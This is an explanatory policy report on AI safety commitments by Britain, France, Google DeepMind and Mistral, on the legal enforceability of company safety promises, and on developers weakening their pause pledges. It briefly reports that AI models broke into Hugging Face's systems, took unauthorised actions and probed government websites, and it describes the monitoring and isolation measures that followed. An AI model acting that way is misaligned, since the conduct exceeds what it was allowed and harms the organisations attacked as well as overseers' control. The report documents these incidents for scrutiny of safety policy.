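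Reynolds has a point about Britain's weak bargaining position. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, and Britain is a small enough market that a company might delay a release there rather than change a model. American companies generally still sell their newest models in the EU despite its binding AI law, but the EU is a far larger market. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

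Keeping the rules voluntary does not secure Britain's access to American models. In June 2026, an American export order cut Britain off from Anthropic's two newest models, although Britain had passed no AI law. A British law might annoy American companies, but the larger threat to access comes from the American government, which has its own reasons for restricting exports.

Britain's position is roughly the reverse of Washington's. The Trump administration rejects international rules but has restricted particular models at home, whereas Burnham asks for international checks that his own ministers will not make compulsory in Britain. Britain's two positions are compatible, because developers could not avoid a rule that applied everywhere by moving to a more lenient country. But they make Burnham's case harder to argue abroad, because other governments may ask why they should accept a duty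 Britain has not imposed on itself.

The most recent British initiative was also voluntary. On 4 December, King Charles and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia presented principles for "human-centred" AI, which keep people responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They are easy for companies to support, and that support is no reason to expect the same companies to accept a legal duty.

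### Google DeepMind's two homes

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and left its headquarters in London. For years the unit had its own chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whom foreign officials could treat almost as the head of a British company. That became harder in August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu does not have the chief executive title and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google from California.

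When Burnham wanted to know how worried Google DeepMind was about the pace of progress, he phoned Hassabis. Hassabis could tell him a lot about the research, but he no longer managed the people who build and release the models. For the same reason, his public support for Amodei's slowdown in September is weaker evidence of Google's plans. A promise from Hassabis would be much more credible if Pichai repeated it.

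Even before the reorganisation, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said in July that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

Three governments or groups of governments have some power over the company, and Britain has the least of them.

| | How it could bind Google DeepMind | What it relied on in 2026 |
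|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls, federal contracts and laws that apply to the parent company | A voluntary testing agreement, made in May |
| European Union | The AI Act, for models that Google offers there | The act and its code of practice |
| Britain | A new law on work done in London or on models sold in Britain | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute |

American export controls could even divide the company's staff by nationality. The June order against Anthropic applied to foreign nationals, so a similar order about a Gemini model might bar British researchers in London from a system they had helped to build. The British government could do little more than object, and a counterpart that had negotiated only with that government could do nothing.

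Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework could be compared with either government's position, and the result depends on which one is used. Google is more demanding than the US government on international rules, since Hassabis joined the call for a US-led coalition at the G7. But it looks less demanding on openness than Burnham's guardrails, because it has a mixed record of telling the public about tests.

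The Seoul clause on international agreements covers only those that a company's home government has joined. The signatory was Google, an American company, so a Manchester Compact that Britain joined and the United States did not would arguably put no new obligation on the laboratory in London.

A counterpart should therefore use the American position for anything Washington can block, such as releasing a model abroad. The British position is more useful for judging inspection, because the AI Security Institute tests Google's models and knows how early it gets them. But Google could end that cooperation without breaking British law.

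### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, British politicians tried to hold Google DeepMind to its Seoul promises. The dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released that spring, and the dates matter:

- 25 March: Google made the model available without a safety report.
- 3 April: a Google product director said that there was no report because the release was "experimental". She added that Google had already run safety tests.
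- 16 April: Google published a model card with only a brief section on safety.
- 28 April: Google added a 17-page document with details of particular evaluations. It found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.
- 29 August: the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 parliamentarians.

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories from several political parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and demanded that it treat any model the public can use as deployed, publish a timetable for its future safety reports, and say which governments and outside organisations test each model, and when.

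In reply, Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the AI Security Institute. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the outside testers. But it also said that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing a particular model's test results, which weakens the complaint about lateness. Google's excuse that the model was "experimental" is even weaker, because the model was deployed in any ordinary sense. Google had given it to all its free users within days, saying that it wanted to get its best model to more people as soon as possible.

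The parliamentarians' strongest complaint was that Google had not named its outside testers. Signatories had promised to disclose how any outside bodies, such as governments, took part in testing. For five months after the release, Google did not say whether the British institute had taken part. In April, Fortune (2025) received only a general statement that Google had tested the model before release.

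The late access broke no clear promise either, since the Seoul signatories agreed to consider evaluations by outside bodies only "as appropriate". But the British government's own testers received a London laboratory's model after millions of people could already use it, so nothing they found could have delayed its release.

Google's record on publishing safety reports was not the worst that year. TIME notes that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 more than a month after releasing it, and that OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for a research tool. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, said the group had focused on Google because it was nearby. The signatories addressed their letter to Hassabis as the head of a company in their own country, although his employer in California had made the commitments.

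### France as a host

French President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit in February 2025 to advertise France as a place to build AI. He announced €109 billion of investment and told delegates he favoured cutting red tape. But he defended regulation after Vance attacked it. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the BBC.

The Paris summit's declaration set no risk thresholds, the most difficult part of the summit's original task. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed in Seoul to use the Paris meeting to define thresholds for risks that would require an international response. Anthropic, which had wanted more on safety, called the event a "missed opportunity". The omission is some evidence of French priorities, since a host has considerable influence over a summit's agenda, although the Trump administration would probably have refused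 any thresholds.

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, France again invited companies to join governments. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation to AI executives unprecedented for the G7 and see it as a continuation of French strategy in Paris. The leaders talked mostly about supply chains, sharing information on incidents, and infrastructure. Their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for developers to report how they manage risk, even though officials had updated it in May. All seven governments had to agree on the texts, so France may not have been responsible for the omission.

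France's most consequential position was on the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, as negotiations on the law were ending, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. They preferred codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The final act nonetheless has binding duties for all developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable models. France approved it with the other member states in 2024.

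A foreign government cannot infer French policy from Macron's speeches alone, because France argued for lighter rules than the ones it now has to apply and can change those rules only with other EU members. By contrast, a British government with a majority in Parliament could pass or repeal its own AI law.

### What Mistral has promised

Mistral, one of the original Seoul signatories, promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit but missed the deadline. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral among the signatories that had not fully kept the promise, and METR lists it among those without a published framework.

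Mistral had still not fixed this by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June. Its reviewers gave Mistral an F, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3, compared with a C and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. They told Mistral to publish a "full safety framework" and said that its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. It is unclear from the word "full" whether Mistral had already published something shorter.

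The grade measures disclosure as well as conduct, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly. Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire, but Google DeepMind did. The reviewers also gave marks for plans to prevent AI from destroying humanity, a danger Mistral's leaders consider remote. These points do not excuse Mistral's missing framework, because the company chose to sign a pledge that required one.

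Mistral's attitude to European law is harder to classify. In early July 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the heads of more than 40 other European companies asked the EU in an open letter to delay the AI Act's main obligations by two years. Later that month Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the act. The two actions are compatible, but the signature is better evidence that Mistral expected the law to apply than that it welcomed the rules.

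The companies got part of what they wanted. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 as planned. A year later, the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues. This delay mostly helps businesses that use models like Mistral's, so it helps Mistral less directly than delaying the duties on developers would have.

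Signing the code may also have led Mistral to write down more about safety than it has published. The code requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission, but they don't have to publish all of it. Counterparts outside the EU might therefore know less about Mistral than officials in Brussels do.

Mistral's position on military use does not visibly differ from the French state's. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gave its forces and agencies access to Mistral's models, running on French infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute lists Mistral among the companies actively seeking defence partnerships. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so any limits on this work depend on the ministry and the terms of its contract.

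No dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon has become public in France, but the ministry may not have asked Mistral for anything the company wanted to refuse.

### Is France protecting a national champion?

A national champion is a company that a government favours because it wants a strong domestic competitor in an important industry. If Mistral is one, France may be calling for light regulation to help Mistral rather than because of its view of the risks, and it might accept stricter rules once Mistral no longer needs the help.

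The negotiations in 2023 fit this explanation well. France opposed binding rules on foundation models only months after Mistral, which would have had to follow them, was founded. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, publicly argued against strict rules. The state has other reasons to want Mistral to succeed. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in the company, the armed forces rely on Mistral's models, and Macron invited the company to sit with the G7 leaders beside much larger American companies.

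But Germany and Italy signed the same paper, and Italy had no comparably important developer to protect. All three governments may have believed that strict rules would leave Europe further behind in AI, and Mistral's managers could have believed this too without having persuaded any of them. Lobbying and shared belief would both produce similar statements, so similarity alone does not prove favouritism.

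French policy has also helped Mistral's competitors. Macron has courted foreign investors and gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same access to leaders in Évian as Mistral. France's G7 declaration on children calls for chatbots that adapt to a user's age, which would burden Mistral's chatbot as well as American ones. Mistral is also not entirely French, since the Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025.

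Favouritism therefore explains France's position in 2023 better than it explains everything France has done since. France's response to a rule that burdened Mistral much more than its American rivals would be a clearer test. An enforceable version of the Seoul commitments would be such a rule, because Google DeepMind already has a published framework and Mistral would have to produce one.

A government negotiating with Britain or France has different reasons to doubt each country's promises. Burnham may sincerely offer something that Pichai or Trump can block. Mistral depends more on Macron's goodwill than Google does on Burnham's, but Mistral's agreement with Macron is poor evidence that either would accept a burdensome limit.

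## What legal weight does a company's promise carry abroad?

A company's safety promise does not bind its home state under international law, and a foreign government can seldom enforce it against the company. Some promises become enforceable under domestic law, most directly in California, New York and the European Union, but usually only officials there can enforce them. A company's home government can also lawfully order it to do the opposite of what it promised.

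### Who can bind a state

In the early 1970s Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, to stop it testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, French leaders said publicly that France would stop after its 1974 series of tests. According to the ICJ's summary of *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the judges found by nine votes to six that the dispute was over because these statements had created a legal obligation, even though France had signed no treaty and got nothing in return.

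The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, later drew up ten guiding principles on such declarations. These are the most relevant to AI:

- A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind the state by virtue of the office. Other representatives may be able to, but only if the state has authorised them and only within their own field.
- The declaration must be public and show that the state means to bind itself. It can be spoken or written, and addressed to one state or to the whole world.
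- Its terms must be clear and specific. If there is doubt about how far the obligation goes, the narrower reading applies.
- The state cannot revoke the obligation arbitrarily. It matters whether others relied on the promise and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

A precise promise by a foreign minister at the Security Council in September 2026 might have bound the minister's country. Altman and Amodei, as chief executives, spoke there only for their companies. A government could in theory authorise an executive to speak for it, but their own government had rejected their position the day before.

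A statement from someone in the right office must also be specific to bind a state. Trump can bind the United States, but "I don't mind guardrails" is far too vague. Treasury Secretary Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI is more specific, but he does not hold one of the three offices and he gave two versions. If his words created any obligation, it would probably be the narrower version, that a human must take part in launching a major military operation.

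Judges have also been reluctant to find promises of this kind. In two 1986 judgments, the ICJ found no sign that the states had meant their declarations to bind them. The Commission also notes that countries without nuclear weapons doubted the assurances that the nuclear powers gave them in 1995, and it thought the wording of the assurances justified those doubts.

### When a company's conduct counts as its government's

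A state can be responsible for a company's actions even though the company cannot make promises on the state's behalf. The International Law Commission (2001) set out the rules in its articles on state responsibility, and three of them could apply to an AI developer.

Article 5 covers bodies that have governmental powers under their state's law, but only when they use those powers. For example, a railway company with its own police acts for the state when it arrests someone, but not when it sells a ticket. Under Article 8, conduct counts as the state's if a person or group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

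The ICJ interpreted "control" strictly in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States over the contras, a rebel force that Washington funded and supplied. The judges held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras but not for their abuses in general. Responsibility for the abuses would have required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control", but it was trying an individual, not deciding a state's responsibility.

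Anthropic's safety promises are clearly its own under these rules. American law gives it no governmental powers, and its dispute with the Pentagon over military use is good evidence that Washington does not control its policies. In June 2026, however, it cut off foreign users because the Commerce Department ordered it to. A foreign government could attribute the cutoff to the United States under Article 8, but it would hardly need to, because the order was itself an act of the American government. It would be harder to identify an international obligation that the order broke.

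DeepSeek is closer to its government. It signed an industry pledge organised by a ministry-guided alliance, and officials have praised it. These ties would not make DeepSeek's releases China's responsibility, because Nicaragua showed that the contras depended much more heavily on the United States and still lost most of its argument about them. If an official told DeepSeek to withhold a model's weights from foreigners, that act would probably count as China's. But a foreign government would have to prove that the instruction existed, which would be very difficult if the official gave it privately.

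State media's approval of DeepSeek's release policy is not adoption under Article 11. In the usual example of adoption, the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the ICJ held that the occupation became Iran's own act once the country's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Beijing would have to do something comparable, such as presenting DeepSeek's policy to other governments as China's own.

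Governments can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm by private parties. If an American model escaped and attacked hospitals in Canada, Canada could argue that the US government had failed to take reasonable precautions, without claiming that the government controlled the developer. But Canada would have to show what precautions international law requires, and governments have not agreed on any for frontier AI.

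### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Domestic law is more useful to someone who wants to hold a company to its word. The table compares five routes.

| Law | Who can act | Penalty | What a foreign government gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Published frameworks and summaries of tests |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The same, and possibly reports of incidents |
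| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Direct protection for EU members, little for others |
| Consumer-protection law | Regulators and, in many places, customers | Varies, up to 10% of worldwide turnover in Britain | Power over companies that sell to its own consumers |
| US securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Compensation for investors, and civil penalties | Rights only if it owns shares |

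### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, lets a company decide what to promise and then requires it to keep that promise. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

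A company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer whose new model exceeded a threshold could therefore raise the threshold and then release the model. The attorney general could not sue merely because the old promise was stronger. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

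SB 53's rules on releases are firmer than the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for publishing test results. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part, before or when it deploys a model. If Google released a model today the way it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it would probably break the law. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, but a model available to every free user would be unlikely to qualify.

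*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under California's SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

The law also did not cover an incident over the summer in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, but a loss of control normally counts only if it kills or injures someone. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks the narrow coverage was a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had originally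 opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's RAISE Act will be similar when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, describes a few important differences. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, and large developers will have to register with it and help pay for it. Legislators have already weakened the penalties. The maximum for a first violation was originally $10 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Customers and campaigners will not be able to sue under the act. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, as AEI's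 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

Foreign governments have no right to enforce these state laws, but they can read what companies publish under them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 have consequences around the world, which is plausible for published information. A summary posted for Californians is equally available in Delhi or Brussels. Incident reports are less accessible. California can share them with its own officials and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments, and the yearly public report will be anonymous. New York's department may share reports with other governmental bodies at its discretion. If that includes foreign ones, New York could become a useful source for them.

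Both states also require a large developer's framework to explain how it takes account of international standards. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, mention only agreements that the company's home government has joined. Under the state laws, American developers might have to address the standards that Britain is preparing for the G20 even if the US government rejected them. But developers only have to describe their approach, which could be to adopt very little.

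### The European Union

European law gives officials much more power over American developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. It can also fine a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

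The code of practice is still voluntary. If a company signs it and then ignores it, the Commission can fine the company for breaking the act but not for breaking the code itself. A company that never signed has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them. Signing therefore adds less to a company's obligations than it might seem to, but it gives officials a detailed text to check the company's conduct against.

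Only the Commission can impose these fines. European businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists can warn it about dangerous models. Governments outside the EU have no comparable role and cannot demand the safety documents that a company gives the Commission. They may still benefit if the company finds it cheaper to make one safe model for everyone than a separate one for Europe.

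### Customers and shareholders

Consumer-protection law applies to a safety promise that a company uses to win customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue a company for deceiving consumers. They would have to show that the claim mattered to people deciding whether to use the product. This is easier to show for a promise about children's safety than for one about biological weapons. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order.

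EU consumer law deals with broken pledges more directly. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a code of conduct that a company has told consumers it follows can count as misleading them. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what people buy. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a certain date might qualify if a company had advertised it, but a promise to assess risks "as appropriate" almost certainly would not.

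Britain has some legal power over American developers even without an AI law. Since April 2025, its competition regulator has not needed to go to court before fining companies for breaking consumer law. A developer that falsely told British customers it had tested a model would risk a fine, but the regulator could not make it test the model.

Securities law protects people who buy shares. Since Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, its investors have been able to sue over important false statements in the prospectus, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they would have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. The SEC can also bring its own cases.

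Vague assurances that a company takes safety seriously rarely lead to liability. A statement that it tests every model before release is riskier, because investors can compare it with what the company does. Warning investors about a risk may not protect a company if the problem has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let investors proceed with a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, for warning that data problems might happen when it allegedly already knew of one. An AI developer could face the same argument if it warned investors that its models might escape when they already had.

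A foreign government could use these rights only as an investor. If its sovereign wealth fund had bought Anthropic shares on an American exchange, the fund could sue for its losses after Anthropic broke a safety promise. The fund could not make Anthropic keep the promise, and it would have no claim if breaking the promise made the company richer.

### Attempts to remove the state laws

The Trump administration wants to get rid of state laws like these. According to DWT, an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge any that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, and California's and New York's laws could be prime targets. The president's policy framework also calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

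An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to find that it conflicted with federal law or the Constitution. California was still carrying out SB 53 in November 2026. If the federal government succeeds in blocking the law, companies' frameworks will become mostly voluntary again, at least in the United States, and California's attorney general will no longer be able to punish a company for dropping its promises.

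### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Competition law can make it illegal for companies to jointly make a promise that each could make alone. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

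Most of the alleged coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the complaint also cites the statement signed in July by employees of several developers. The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that a company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

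The evidence of an agreement looks thin. Someone can praise a rival's essay without making a deal with him, and American courts usually require more than similar public statements to prove one. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models within days, which would be odd if they had just agreed to hold back. A class action filed in September would normally still be in its early stages in December, so the filing is little indication of how a court will rule.

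An actual agreement among developers would be harder to defend under antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers might distinguish their case by agreeing on tests instead of speed, since courts have often tolerated common safety standards. But the speed limits in Amodei's plan are much closer to the engineers' ban. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

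Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver to begin. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute, but customers could still sue. Congress could create an exemption. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already gives companies a defence in antitrust cases when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has sponsored for national defence. Trump has dismissed the calls for a slowdown, so he seems unlikely to sponsor such an agreement. A foreign government that obtained a joint promise from American developers to slow down might therefore be relying on an agreement that an American court could strike down.

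### When the law requires a company to break its word

Suppose Anthropic promised in its framework to let Britain's AI Security Institute test every new model before release. If it neglected to do so, California could sue it under SB 53 for up to $1 million. But if the Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing the model, as it did with two models in June 2026, Anthropic would have to break the promise, and California could not punish it, because SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. Nor does it apply where it conflicts with a developer's federal contracts, so an agency could override part of a framework by writing a contract that required something else.

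The penalties for disobeying the US government are also far heavier. An executive who wilfully violates export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, whereas no executive would go to prison under SB 53 for breaking a promise to Britain. Even a lawful refusal can be expensive, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

Britain would have no claim against the United States just because an American order had prevented a company from keeping its promise. It might have one if the president had publicly and specifically promised to leave the institute's access open, since a state cannot arbitrarily revoke such an obligation. A contract between Britain and Anthropic would help less, because contracts often excuse a party from performing if its own government forbids it.

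The EU is in a stronger position because it can penalise the company itself. If the US government forbade a developer from giving European officials information that the AI Act required, the Commission could still fine the developer. The developer could limit its liability by withdrawing the model from Europe, but Europeans would then lose access to it.

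## How well have companies and governments kept their AI safety promises?

AI companies have mostly continued to test their models and publish some of the results, as they promised. They have been quicker to weaken their promises to stop development, although OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026. Governments have kept their testing bodies and most of their laws, but several have dropped or delayed other promises. The evidence about companies is better because researchers have scored them against the text of the commitments they signed, which nobody appears to have done for governments.

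### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple did in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

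*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if the researchers found one of its own documents, available by the end of 2024, showing that it had done what the question asked. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

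- The average score was 53 percent.
- OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, 13 percent.
- The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.
- The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. Each scored at least 60 percent.

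These figures measure what companies disclosed, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The score for protecting weights is probably the least reliable, because a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how. Some zeros went to companies such as Palantir that mostly do not develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

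The scores can also be too generous. A company could earn a point for outside testing by documenting that the testing took place, even if the testers had little time or access. A high score also does not prove that the pledge changed what a company does. OpenAI, for example, was already hiring outsiders to attack its models before July 2023.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The companies made their promises in public, but nobody set up a way to monitor them. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did about each part. Such reports would take little effort and would have settled many of the 480 judgements.

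### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

In the Seoul commitments, each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, which is much easier to check. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by March of that year.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. Magic and the South Korean company Naver published theirs in the summer of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the days before or during the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which it said it would finish within three months but took about six. Nvidia, which signed just before the summit, has also published a framework, bringing the total to twelve.

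The other eight were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. METR's total was still 12 in December 2025. There is no full count for late 2026.

Some of the eight have a partial excuse. The pledge concerns frontier models, and Inflection may have had none to write a framework about, because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax do not have that excuse.

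A company can publish a safety framework and still not follow it. Google had one when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

### Why companies weakened their promises to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up with their abilities. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

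Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Anthropic as saying that the revision separates its advice to the industry from "what we can achieve as an individual company". The company admitted that it had expected more from governments. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes it as saying that getting governments to act on AI safety was "proving to be a long-term project".

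Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful companies will lead the field. This is a serious argument, but it applied just as much in 2023. A promise to pause unilaterally is only worth something if the company keeps it while its rivals continue. Anthropic withdrew the promise as its models came closer to the point where it might have had to pause. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, concluded that Anthropic had gone into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind.

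The change came on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum about military use of Claude, and both news outlets connect the two. The connection is weak, because the promise to pause was about training and Anthropic refused the ultimatum two days later.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

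OpenAI's reason is similar to Anthropic's, since the exception it added to its framework in 2025 also depends on competitors releasing risky systems. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that February that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Axios reports no explanation from Meta.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the index on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, despite its retreat in February, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, although it was one of four companies that had weakened their promises. A company's rank is a poor guide to whether it keeps its promises, because the rank also reflects research, disclosure and much else.

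The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its views. Axios also quotes Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. These are reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

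### The training halts of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted or postponed part of their training twice, partly fulfilling commitments they had already dropped.

| Company and time | What it stopped | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face and signs that a coming model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
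| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning and some hacking tests, on unreleased models | Three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions | Several weeks, and longer for some of the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | Its agents had probed government websites | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | A precaution, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

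Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The model often needs to run code and use tools during this stage, so a model skilled at hacking could do damage before its release.

OpenAI described the first halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had decided on 7 August that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

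OpenAI's response was fairly close to that. It stopped much of the work, wrote stricter rules for isolating models from the internet, and restarted tasks as they met the rules. A significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold when it published the post. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

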